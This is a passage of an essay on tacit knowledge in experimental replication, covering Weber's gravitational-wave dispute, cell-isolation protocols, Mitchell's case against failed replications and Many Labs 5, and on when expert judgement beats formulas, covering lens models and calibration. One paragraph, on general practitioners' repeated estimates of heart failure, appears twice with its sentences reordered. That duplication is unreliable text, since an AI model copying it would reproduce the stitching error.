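*Tacit knowledge and experimental reproduction*, a set of course slides on Collins's 1975 paper about Weber, contrasts this with measuring heat. Physicists can recognise a competent measurement of heat because they already know how heat behaves. When they argued about whose bar detector was competent, they were also arguing about what gravitational waves were like. Collins wrote at the time that they might soon decide Weber's claims were "completely spurious, or on the other hand, revolutionary".

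### How the dispute ended

By about 1975, hardly anyone else still believed Weber. Collins pointed out that no single experiment had refuted him, and that his critics also found fault with one another's detectors. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, describe the end of such a dispute as a social agreement that settles at once which theory is correct, which experiments to rely on and which scientists have the necessary skill. Until then, scientists have to choose between conflicting results by judging one another's competence, and that judgement is itself collective tacit knowledge.

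The physicist and historian of science Allan Franklin disagreed. He argued that Weber's critics had good grounds for rejecting his claims, and that those grounds did not depend on first deciding whether the waves existed.

The critics calibrated their detectors by giving the bars small electrical pushes of known energy and checking whether the apparatus registered them. They found that their own method of analysing the signal picked up these pulses much better than Weber's. Weber accepted this but said that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his method would suit. Some critics then analysed their own records by his method and still found no excess.

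Other physicists also found mistakes in Weber's analysis. David Douglass, at the University of Rochester, discovered an error in Weber's computer program that had produced nearly all the coincidences on one tape covering several days. More embarrassingly, Weber had reported an excess of coincidences between his bar and Douglass's, but the two laboratories recorded the time differently, so the signals he had matched were more than four hours apart and no gravitational wave could have caused the excess. Richard Garwin and James Levine of IBM showed by computer simulation that someone who tried various thresholds for counting a jump, and kept the best, could produce an excess like Weber's from pure noise. Weber corrected his errors but went on claiming detections until he died in 2000.

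Collins answered that the calibration assumes an electrical push affects a bar in the same way as a gravitational wave, and since nobody had knowingly observed such a wave, Weber could have rejected that assumption. That is true, but it doesn't answer the problem with the clocks. A physicist could see that problem without knowing anything about gravitational waves beyond their speed, or deciding who was more skilled at hanging aluminium bars. Weber's method had found a signal where there could not have been one, so a signal it found elsewhere was much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

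Collins's method also limits his account. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) recommends that sociologists explain what scientists believe without considering whether it is true, so that they cannot explain a belief simply by saying that it was correct. But a historian who sets aside whether Weber was right cannot then conclude that the reasons for rejecting him were poor. Collins may well be correct that physicists had to agree among themselves when to stop listening to Weber. Franklin conceded that no formal rule determined when, but he thought their decision was reasonable on the evidence they had.

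In September 2015, four months after Collins's interview, the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves from two colliding black holes. These waves were far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered. Weber had been right that gravitational waves exist, but he hadn't detected them, as his critics had said.

### A year spent on stirring

An appeal to missing detail can also be justified. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible research* (2014) describes a collaboration between the breast-cancer researcher Mina Bissell's laboratory in Berkeley and a group in Boston, which William Hines and colleagues reported that year. Both groups broke down breast tissue into separate cells and sorted them by machine according to the molecules on their surfaces. They used the same tissue and protocol but kept getting different profiles of cells. After about a year of checking every step, they traced the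 difference to how fast each group stirred the tissue while breaking it down.

Written protocols had not revealed the problem. According to a reader's comment beneath the article, the researchers found it only when they did the experiment side by side. Like the short lead on the laser, the stirring had gone unnoticed, in this case because it was part of one of the most basic steps and people naturally looked at the complicated ones first.

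Other biologists have run into similar trouble. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* compares ways of separating mouse breast cells. A slow overnight method worked reliably, but several fast methods, followed as published, released very few of one important type of cell. The paper concludes that the fast methods are hard to use well without knowing every detail from the people who developed them, not that they fail. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why replicating cancer research is important but often unsuccessful*, a large project set out to repeat 193 cancer experiments but had to cut the list to 50, partly because protocols left out details such as how quickly to stir a flask.

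In *The risks of the replication drive*, Bissell (2013) wrote that people in her own laboratory often need months, or even a year, to repeat one of its earlier experiments, so an outsider who gives up after six months may discredit good work. She thought anyone who couldn't repeat a result should telephone the original scientists and, if that failed, visit their laboratory or invite one of them over. She added that the visitors should pay, because the trip would cost little compared with the time it saved.

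Two laboratories can settle such a question without agreeing about who is more skilled, as one of Bissell's examples shows. Scientists at the biotechnology company Genentech could not reproduce the shape of her cell colonies, although they had worked in her laboratory and knew the method well. The two groups exchanged cells and gels and found that the problem was the cells, which Genentech had obtained from an outside cell bank. If Genentech's scientists had been handling good cells badly, Bissell's cells should have failed for them too.

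As this example suggests, a failed replication may have nothing to do with skill. The Scholarly Kitchen mentions laboratories that got conflicting results because batches of collagen from the same supplier varied, and others that couldn't repeat their own work after moving to a university with slightly different water. A scientist who tells another laboratory to improve its technique may also be mistaken about the cause.

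Bissell's advice is fair to scientists whose results are true, but it makes a false result hard to expose. She expected false findings to disappear eventually, after careful scientists had repeatedly failed to reproduce them. But that leaves open who counts as careful. If scientists take a failed replication as a sign that the replicator wasn't careful enough, the experimenter's regress begins again.

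### Mitchell's case against failed replications

The Harvard psychologist Jason Mitchell went much further than Bissell. In *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications* (2014), he argued that a failed replication has no meaningful scientific value. There are so many ways to spoil an experiment, he reasoned, that the most likely explanation of any failure is that the experimenter made a mistake. He admitted to many mistakes of his own, such as once analysing a dozen copies of the same brain scans instead of scans from different people.

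Critics of Mitchell's field often reply that if other people follow the recipe and fail, the recipe or the finding must be flawed. Mitchell answered with a cookbook he loves, whose dishes never look as good when he makes them as they do in the photographs. Its recipes don't specify how thin a "thinly" sliced onion should be, or that the cook has to peel it, because the writers assume she knows. He thought the methods section of a paper leaves out just as much. To get clear brain scans, for example, researchers in his laboratory plead with volunteers not to cough or wiggle a foot, but they never mention this in print.

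Mitchell also argued that positive evidence counts for infinitely more than negative evidence, since one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. He concluded that someone who doubts an effect must explain how the original result came about, perhaps by finding a flaw in the method, and not just report a failure to replicate it.

Mitchell's cookbook argument shows that failed replications have less value than they would if experimenters never made mistakes, but he concludes that they have no value. Suppose a reader thinks an effect has a 50% chance of being real. Suppose also that replicators ruin half their experiments, that a ruined experiment never shows the effect, and that a sound one shows it 90% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A replication will then fail 55% of the time if the effect is real and about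 97.5% of the time if it isn't. One failure should lower the reader's confidence from 50% to 36%, and four independent failures should lower it to about 9%. A failure would be worthless only if the replicators had no chance of detecting the effect even if it were real.

Independence matters here because if all four laboratories worked from an article that omitted the same crucial detail, their failures would be little more evidence than one failure. This is the strongest version of Mitchell's argument, though he doesn't make it, and it applies well to the physicists who all built lasers with long leads.

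The blog post *Jason Mitchell's essay* (2014) makes the same point about degrees of belief with two examples. In both, the first study finds that two groups differ by half a standard deviation, and the second finds no difference. If the first laboratory was rigorous and the second was using a delicate instrument for the first time, the post suggests a best estimate of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the first study was small, in a field where researchers often try different analyses until one works, and the second was much larger, the best estimate might be about 0.1. Reasonable people could choose other figures, but the failed replication should change the estimate in either case.

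The swan argument has a different weakness. Unlike a black swan, a statistically significant result may be due to chance or to the way somebody analysed the data. In *What does a failed replication really mean?*, the political scientist Esarey (2014) points out that Mitchell considers many possible explanations for a failure but only one for a success. Esarey's counterexample is cold fusion, which physicists rejected largely because team after team could not make it work. Mitchell himself provides other explanations for a success later in his essay, when he warns that researchers who allow themselves enough flexibility can produce any result, "even those that are patently false". Mistakes such as analysing the same scans twelve times can create an effect as well as hide one.

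Esarey did agree with Mitchell that people should treat a single failed replication with caution. He simulated studies of effects that were all real and reasonably large, and assumed that sceptical replicators would nudge their results towards zero by half of the typical random error. About 30% of the replications missed the effect. Without the nudge, his other assumptions give about 16%.

Mitchell's own examples also suggest that an appeal to skill is convincing when researchers have separate evidence for the effect and go on to identify what went wrong. In the early years of brain scanning, memory tasks often failed to activate the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Researchers rightly suspected their methods, because patients with damage to the hippocampus could not form new memories. They eventually found that only some tasks activated it, especially ones that asked people to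 link two arbitrary things.

His example from social psychology is much less convincing. One paper had found that Asian women did better on a mathematics test after a reminder that they were Asian than after a reminder that they were women. Of two attempts to repeat it, one succeeded and one failed. Mitchell took this as proof that some replicators can't produce an effect "even when that effect is known to be reliable". But the question was whether the effect is reliable, and he answered it by counting the success as a good experiment and the failure as a bad one.

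Mitchell also undermined his claim that the necessary knowledge is tacit. A footnote lists eight of the "many hundreds" of things his laboratory has learned to do, such as checking that volunteers can see the edges of the screen, hear instructions over the intercom and reach the response box comfortably. These are useful instructions, and any other laboratory could follow them. If he thought that a replication had failed because the volunteers were cold or needed the bathroom, he could say so and somebody could repeat the study.

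### Many Labs 5

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported that it had repeated 97 positive findings from psychology and reproduced only 36. For eleven of these studies, the original researchers had objected to the replication plans before the work began, and the replicators had not fully resolved their objections. Only one of the eleven replications succeeded. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues suggested in 2016 that poor designs explained many of the project's failures. A large project has since tested whether better instructions would make failed replications in psychology succeed.

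Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, retested ten of those eleven studies because they could not recruit enough laboratories for the other one. They prepared two versions of each replication. One followed the 2015 protocol. For the other, they revised the protocol to meet the original authors' objections and sent it to a journal, where the original authors reviewed it before anyone collected data. If the original authors were unavailable or unwilling, the editor asked other experts. Where they had the resources, the teams made every change the reviewers thought important.

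Some of the changes were substantial. One of the ten studies, by Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich, tested whether people think misfortune is more likely after someone has tempted fate. The 2015 team had recruited participants online, while the revised version tested participants in laboratories. Other revisions used participants closer in age or nationality to the original ones, or changed materials that would not have suited a new country.

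A median of 6.5 laboratories worked on each study, and the median total sample was about 1,280 people, compared with 76 in the original studies. For half of the studies, the organisers could randomly assign participants within each laboratory to one version of the protocol or the other, so differences between laboratories could not explain any difference between the protocols' results.

The effects are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

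| | Median effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 | 10 of 10 |
| 2015 replications | 0.11 | 1 of 10 |
| New replications, 2015 protocol | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
| New replications, revised protocol | 0.05 | 2 of 10 |

The two extra successes under the revised protocols could easily be luck. On average, the revisions increased the effects by 0.002 in one analysis and 0.014 in another. The first estimate had a margin of error of about 0.04, so expert advice can't have closed much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.05. When Ebersole and colleagues combined the original studies with all three sets of replications, the combined effects were on average 78% smaller than the original ones.

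This is strong evidence against the explanation that Gilbert and his colleagues proposed, at least for these ten studies. The explanation was most plausible for these studies because their authors had objected before the replications failed, so the objections could not have been excuses for the failure.

This is weaker evidence against tacit skill in general. The experts improved written plans, so they could add only what they could put into words. Nobody tested whether an original author could have produced the effects by running the sessions herself or by training the people who did. The Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due to poor replication* allows for this possibility, noting that if the findings are replicable, nobody yet understands the conditions they need. But anyone who says that the experiments require a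 special skill has to explain why neither the original authors nor the other reviewers mentioned it.

More recent work covers many more findings but is less informative about skill. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, using the original materials where they were relevant and available. Other researchers reviewed the plans beforehand. The samples typically gave a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, yet only 151 claims, or 55%, replicated. Peer review and adequate samples therefore don't guarantee a successful replication. But the project had no comparison group with unreviewed plans, so it doesn't show how much the reviewers' expertise helped, and some of the failures may still be due to missing knowledge.

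### A test for the appeal to skill

When a researcher blames a failed replication on missing skill, the original result should still stand if the researcher can identify the skill, teach it to someone else, and so restore the effect while the people producing and measuring it don't know which result to expect.

An author can identify a skill without putting it fully into words. Checkhov could not have written down exactly how much grease a thread needed, but he could show people. But the author should commit to an explanation before anyone tries again. If after each failure she blames something new, first the stirring, then the temperature, then the cells, her explanations fit any result and give nobody a reason to believe her. Sometimes the author doesn't know what the skill is, as happened in Berkeley and Boston, and the two laboratories have to work side by side to find it.

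Teaching the skill shows that the effect doesn't depend on one person. Olena's *Potential Causes of Irreproducibility Revealed* describes, for example, a project on how cultured cells respond to cancer drugs, in which five groups got different results even though they shared protocols, reagents and cells. HMS LINCS, a research centre at Harvard Medical School that took part, traced the differences to several technical causes, including uneven cell growth across the plates and some scientists' use of a chemical signal as a substitute for counting cells. Once the researchers had improved the procedure, technicians with no previous experience of it could match results from two years earlier.

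But people can also teach each other to make a mistake. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint light. Dozens of French scientists learned to see the effect. When physicists abroad could not, defenders of N-rays suggested that the physicists' eyes weren't sensitive or practised enough. In 1904, the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory and secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. Blondlot went on reporting the spectrum as before. He had named the skill and taught it to others, but it failed this blind test, so seeing the effect no longer counted as evidence for N-rays.

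A blind test can be simple. If a biologist says that gentle stirring produces a certain profile of cells, a colleague could stir four flasks gently and four fast, then label all eight with random numbers. The biologist would then have to pick out the four gentle ones from the profiles alone, with a one in 70 chance of getting them all right by guessing. Psychologists could randomly choose which laboratories the original author trains, and use assistants who don't know which condition each volunteer is in. In physics, LIGO's managers sometimes secretly added false signals to the detectors' data to see whether the scientists would find them, and in 2010 the team spent months analysing one before learning that it was false. A team that can find such signals has shown its skill before anybody agrees about the real ones, which the experimenter's regress seems to make impossible. But the false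 signals have to resemble real ones, so this test depends on having a good theory of the waves.

The sapphire measurements would mostly pass this test, although they weren't blinded. The lack of blinding matters less than it did for N-rays, because mistakes in measuring Q usually lower the measured value.

A result can pass the test and still be misinterpreted. The Berkeley and Boston groups learned why their profiles differed, but this didn't establish which profile was closer to the cells in a living breast. *Of Mice and Women* explains that the enzymes used to break down tissue can cut off the molecules the machine uses to sort cells, creating what looks like a separate population. A skilled technician could produce this false population every time, even in a blind test.

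Teaching a skill may also take months that neither laboratory can spare. In the meantime, other scientists can allow for missing skill by giving a failed replication less weight. How much less should depend on whether the original author's methods have worked for other people before, and on whether she is willing to teach them to a visitor.

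## How accurate experts are where feedback is good and where it is poor

To find out how often experienced people are right, researchers need records of many judgements and their outcomes. A dispute over a failed replication can't show this, though it may reveal that one scientist has a skill that another lacks. Psychologists have been collecting such records since the mid-20th century, and some of the earliest were about their own profession.

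### Clinicians and simple formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as students' success and patients' violence. According to *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in general. For example, if only 5% of a hospital's patients become violent, a clinician who notices a patient's angry manner should start from 5% and adjust, but may think only about the manner.

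In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues combined the results of 136 such studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 found no difference. The formulas did much better at predicting college grades, throat infections and suicide attempts, among other things. These results are less one-sided than Meehl's review, since clinicians did at least as well as the formulas in more than half of the studies. But clinicians rarely did better, even though people usually consult an expert because they expect him to notice things a formula leaves out.

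Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching a candidate in field tests and interviewing him, Kahneman felt he knew the man and could tell how well he would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that these assessments were almost worthless. This feedback was accurate, but it was a statistic about many candidates, and Kahneman still felt just as sure about each new one. He later called this the "illusion of validity".

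### Shanteau's two lists

Other psychologists had been studying chess masters and physicists, and came away impressed. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that both groups of researchers were right about the experts they had studied. Those who found flawed judgement had mostly looked at people who predict human behaviour, while those who found great skill had looked at people whose subject matter stays the same. In his view, competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge, personality, thinking skills and strategies. He listed the features of tasks that go with good and poor performance:

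| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each task is unique |
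| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| they can break the problem into parts | they have to judge it as a whole |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Shanteau found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, chess masters, test pilots, photo interpreters, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, accountants and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. For instance, an auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

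These lists fit the claim that skill depends on feedback, but they can't prove it. A grain inspector's work has nearly all the favourable features, so it is hard to tell which of them matter. Physicists, accountants and insurance analysts have also learned a lot of explicit theory, so their success doesn't show that people can do without it. Livestock judges and grain inspectors are probably better examples of skill that comes mainly from practice. Psychiatrists and court judges are on the list of poor performers despite many years of formal education, but most of that education covers medicine or law rather than how to weigh uncertain evidence.

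### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Gary Klein, a psychologist who had spent much of his career studying successful experts, worked with Kahneman for several years to find out where they disagreed. They were surprised that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains valid cues and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. They adopted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. On this account, a nurse recognises a sick baby in much the same way as a small child recognises a dog.

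Klein's best-known research was on the commanders of firefighting crews. He and his colleagues expected a commander under pressure to compare two plans, but most commanders thought of only one. A commander would recognise the kind of fire, think of a plan that should work, and imagine carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and he moved on to another only if he couldn't fix the first. Burning buildings are regular enough for this to work, since there are very likely to be signs that a house is about to collapse. But a commander who has learned those signs in ordinary buildings may not recognise the danger in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its protection against heat.

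In another study, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them to describe particular incidents in detail and identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital, then used them to teach new nurses. This knowledge, like the importance of the short lead in the TEA laser, was therefore tacit only until somebody asked the right questions. However, Kahneman and Klein don't report how many healthy babies the nurses also suspected of having an infection, so readers can't work out how strongly a nurse's suspicion indicated one.

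Stock pickers get quick, clear and frequent feedback, since they can find out every day whether a share has gone up, but they lack valid cues. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, people would buy it at once and the price would already have risen. This makes it difficult to predict how a share's price will change, though Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst may still be very good at saying what the share is worth today.

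Correlations between judgements and outcomes are consistent with this. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists one study in which business students' estimates of a company's share price had a correlation of 0.84 with the real figures. In another, 38 professional analysts' predictions of share returns had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real returns. The two studies gave people different information, so the comparison is rough, but the students surely didn't know more about shares than the analysts.

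### Unpredictable outcomes and misleading feedback

Stock pickers get good feedback, but stock returns are almost impossible to predict. Feedback can also be bad when the outcome is quite predictable. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings that teach the wrong lessons "wicked". He borrowed an example from the physician Lewis Thomas, about an early 20th-century doctor who often had hunches that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The hunches kept coming true because he checked by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease.

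A record of the doctor's predictions would have shown excellent accuracy, so it would not have exposed the problem, and more experience would only have made him more confident. A simple experiment could have shown him his mistake in a few weeks, by comparing patients he suspected and touched with patients he suspected but did not touch. To think of that comparison, someone would have had to realise that an examination might cause the outcome it seems to predict. A causal diagram would show this as an arrow from the doctor's hands to the patient's illness.

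Incomplete feedback can also mislead people. Suppose a shop manager orders 100 coats. If she sells 80, she knows how many customers wanted one, but if she sells all 100, she knows only that at least 100 did. She can therefore see when she has ordered too many but not when she has ordered too few, and over time she will tend to underestimate demand. Larrick, Feiler and a colleague found this bias in an experiment, even though the participants knew the basic principles of managing stock and had a financial incentive to be accurate.

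Experts can also learn from evidence that other people have collected. Larrick and Feiler note that medical students don't have to discover treatments by trying them on patients, because they can start with the findings of thousands of earlier studies. A doctor may never learn what happened to most of the patients she sent home, but researchers can follow up a large number of similar patients and tell her what they found. This helps only if the outcome is somewhat predictable, which the toss of a fair coin, for example, is not.

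It isn't always obvious which problem an expert has. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting long-term political and economic forecasts from highly educated experts. His 2005 book reported that their political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, they argue, the 20th century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

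They may be right about the long term, but we risk arguing in a circle if we infer from experts' failures that a field is unpredictable, and then use its unpredictability to explain those failures. Political experts also get poor feedback, since their forecasts take years to test and are often too vague to check. To separate these explanations, someone could ask people clear questions with early deadlines and score their answers.

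An American intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments of this kind, in which thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Each year, the organisers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, report that the superforecasters then became even more accurate, whereas people who had just been lucky would have dropped back towards the average. They cite another study in which superforecasters did about 30% better than American intelligence analysts on the same questions, as measured by the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this score can be the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and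 0.64 if it doesn't.

Some political events are therefore more predictable than the analysts' record suggests, at least in the short term. The superforecasters worked in fields such as pharmacy, law and photography, and none was an expert on the full range of questions. They scored higher than other forecasters on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness, updated their forecasts more often, and shared more information with their teammates. Some had training in probability. They did at least as well as students and less accurate forecasters on tests of probabilistic reasoning and consistency. Yudkowsky would expect this, but intelligent, motivated people might do well at both forecasting and probability without one causing the other.

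### The lens-model equation

Psychologists can separate errors that arise because a task is unpredictable from errors that arise because the judge is poor. The method builds on Egon Brunswik's idea that people judge what they can't observe directly by using cues, which he compared to a lens. An admissions officer, for example, predicts a student's future marks from his school grades, test scores and application essay.

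Researchers first find the weighted sum of these cues that comes closest to the students' actual marks. They then find the weighted sum that comes closest to the officer's predictions. The lens-model equation relates the two:

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All five quantities are correlations:

- *r*ₐ is the officer's accuracy, the correlation between her predictions and the actual marks.
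- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the task, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues matches the actual marks.
- *R*ₛ is her consistency, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues matches her own predictions.
- *G* is the match between the two weighted sums. It is high if she gives each cue about the importance it deserves.
- *C* is the correlation between the parts of her predictions and of the actual marks that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she notices something useful that the researchers left out, or combines the cues in some useful way that a weighted sum can't capture.

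Tacit knowledge can affect more than one of these terms. An officer may have a high *G* because she weights the cues well without knowing what weights she uses. If she has picked up something nobody has thought to measure, it should show up in *C*.

Weather forecasting is a good example of a predictable field. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasts of temperature and rain were highly accurate. For temperature, the correlation with what happened was 0.96. Suppose, for illustration, that *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ are both 0.97, *G* is 0.99 and *C* is 0.5. The forecaster's accuracy would be

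0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.243 × 0.243 ≈ 0.93 + 0.03 = 0.96

Now consider an interviewer who predicts how well applicants will do in a job. Success at work depends on many things she can't observe, so suppose that *R*ₑ is only 0.4. Suppose also that *R*ₛ is 0.7, *G* is 0.8 and *C* is zero. Her accuracy would be

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.22

If a statistics course taught her to weight every cue perfectly and consistently, her accuracy would rise to 0.4. Raising it further would take better cues or a better way to combine them. If she worked in weather forecasting, where *R*ₑ is 0.97, and had the same faults, she would start at 0.54 and could reach 0.97. Formal training therefore improves accuracy much less in an unpredictable field, even for someone who learns all of it.

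### A formula that copies the judge

Researchers derived the weights in Meehl's formulas from actual outcomes. More surprisingly, a formula can beat an expert even when its weights come only from that expert's own judgements. Psychologists call this "bootstrapping".

In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The patients already had independent diagnoses. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each scale and made a formula that imitated that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

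The lens-model equation explains how this can happen. The formula uses the clinician's own weights but applies them the same way every time. This raises *R*ₛ to 1 and removes the *C* term, so the formula's accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ. The interviewer's formula would have an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, compared with her own 0.22. It contains no information about job applicants that she lacks, but it isn't affected by fatigue, distraction or the previous applicant.

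Experts can be inconsistent when they judge the same case twice. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case differed by more than 10 percentage points 38% of the time, and by more than 20 points 13% of the time. Some of the doctors may have recognised the repeated cases, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

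Some of the doctors may have recognised the repeated cases, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Even so, the two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage points 38% of the time, and by more than 20 points 13% of the time.

The formula's advantage disappears if *C* is large enough. If the interviewer's *C* were above about 0.15, perhaps because she noticed how applicants treated the receptionist, she would do better than her own formula. In the temperature example, the forecaster and her formula both score 0.96, because the formula is more consistent but leaves out whatever else she noticed, and the two effects cancel.

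*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens-model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks. On average, a linear formula fitted to the outcomes correlated with them at 0.79 (*R*ₑ), and one fitted to the judges' judgments correlated with those judgments at 0.80 (*R*ₛ). The two formulas' predictions correlated at 0.81 (*G*), and their errors at 0.05 (*C*). The judges' accuracy, measured as the correlation between their judgments and the outcomes, averaged 0.55. The formulas fitted to their judgments averaged 0.64.

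Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn during the task, because they thought such help was rare in real life. Formulas built to copy the judges did better than the judges themselves in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, but the average gain was only 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a margin of error for experts that included zero. For forecasts of temperature and rain, there was no gain. So a formula often beats the person it copies, but usually not by much if that person is an expert.

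### Whether experience and outcomes teach people

Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices after adjusting for differences between the tasks, but no more accurate. The average *C* was 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices, which suggests that experts were using information the researchers had left out. That information may include tacit knowledge. But the experts and novices had mostly judged different things, and the experts' tasks were less predictable. This makes the comparison a weaker test of whether practice improves judgement than one in which both groups judge the same cases.

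Karelaia and Hogarth also found that accuracy rose by 0.18 on average in experiments where people practised a task, typically for about 100 trials. They found no evidence that telling people the outcome after each judgement helped. Telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help, but people also improved without any feedback, so the extra benefit may have been modest.

This is a problem for the simple idea that feedback produces skill. A baker who adds too much water gets a bad loaf almost every time, so she can learn a lot from one loaf. An interviewer who chooses well may still end up with a bad recruit, and if she changes her approach after each disappointment, she may only become less consistent. When outcomes depend heavily on luck, people need to combine many of them to learn anything, which is difficult to do in one's head. However, the experiments often used artificial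 cues in a laboratory, and a hundred trials in an afternoon may not be a fair substitute for ten years on a hospital ward.

### Calibration

A judge is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. Most people are not well calibrated. Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time. American weather forecasters do much better. A 1977 study found that when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

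Calibration is only part of accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which days are more likely to be wet. The forecasters Stewart and his colleagues studied could, and their rainfall forecasts had correlations of 0.71 and 0.74 with what happened. Forecasters have nearly ideal conditions for learning, since they make a numerical forecast every day and find out the next day whether it rained. They have also studied meteorology and use computer models, so their success doesn't show that feedback works without theory. They are less accurate at some other predictions. In a study of seven meteorologists who estimated the chance of hail, the correlation was only 0.43.

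Bridge players also make many uncertain predictions and soon learn the results. Before each hand is played, the players bid, and one pair commits to winning at least a certain number of tricks, called the contract. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Gideon Keren, experienced players' estimates of the chance that a contract would succeed were almost perfectly calibrated.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated this with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw, with very different results. Players succeeded in about 40% of the contracts they had thought impossible or very unlikely, and in only about 75% of those they had thought certain or nearly certain. At two of the tournaments, three players chosen by lot could win up to 200 złoty (about €46), depending on how accurate their predictions were. At the other two, the winners of the draw received a fixed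 100 złoty. Paying for accuracy made no difference, though the incentive was quite small.

These amateurs got clear feedback after every hand, but mostly about whether they had won. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that bridge players rarely put an explicit number on their chances. Unlike a meteorologist who said 90%, a player who thinks "we should manage this" and then fails has no numerical forecast to correct. This may be one reason experience at the table isn't enough to make people well calibrated, although it doesn't explain how Keren's players became so.

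People who are well calibrated about one thing can also be poorly calibrated about another. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted how well they would do in a session and learned their results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but were still overconfident about the next session.

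### Reputations and paper cases

Many of these studies counted people as experts because of their credentials or reputation. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers who admire experts usually find them by asking the experts' colleagues. A fire commander counts as an expert if other firefighters say that a fire would have spread less with him in charge. Firefighters are probably good judges of this, but their opinion isn't the same as a record of his decisions. Larrick and Feiler remark that an astrologer can also reason fluently and consistently and be highly regarded by other astrologers.

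This objection applies to both sides of the argument. Klein's commanders may have been less accurate than their colleagues believed. Some of the clinicians who did worse than formulas may have had a licence and twenty years of practice but no special talent, so their results don't show that the best clinicians would also have done worse. An expert who does worse than a formula can still do much better than a novice, which matters when no formula is available.

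Another objection is that most of the tasks researchers have used to test formulas are ones that suit formulas. In most of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed, people judged written profiles, in which somebody else had already decided what was worth recording. A doctor who meets a patient has to notice the relevant signs herself, and much of her skill may lie in noticing them. Karelaia and Hogarth found that, in tasks with more than three cues, average accuracy was 0.62 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.46 when researchers supplied them.

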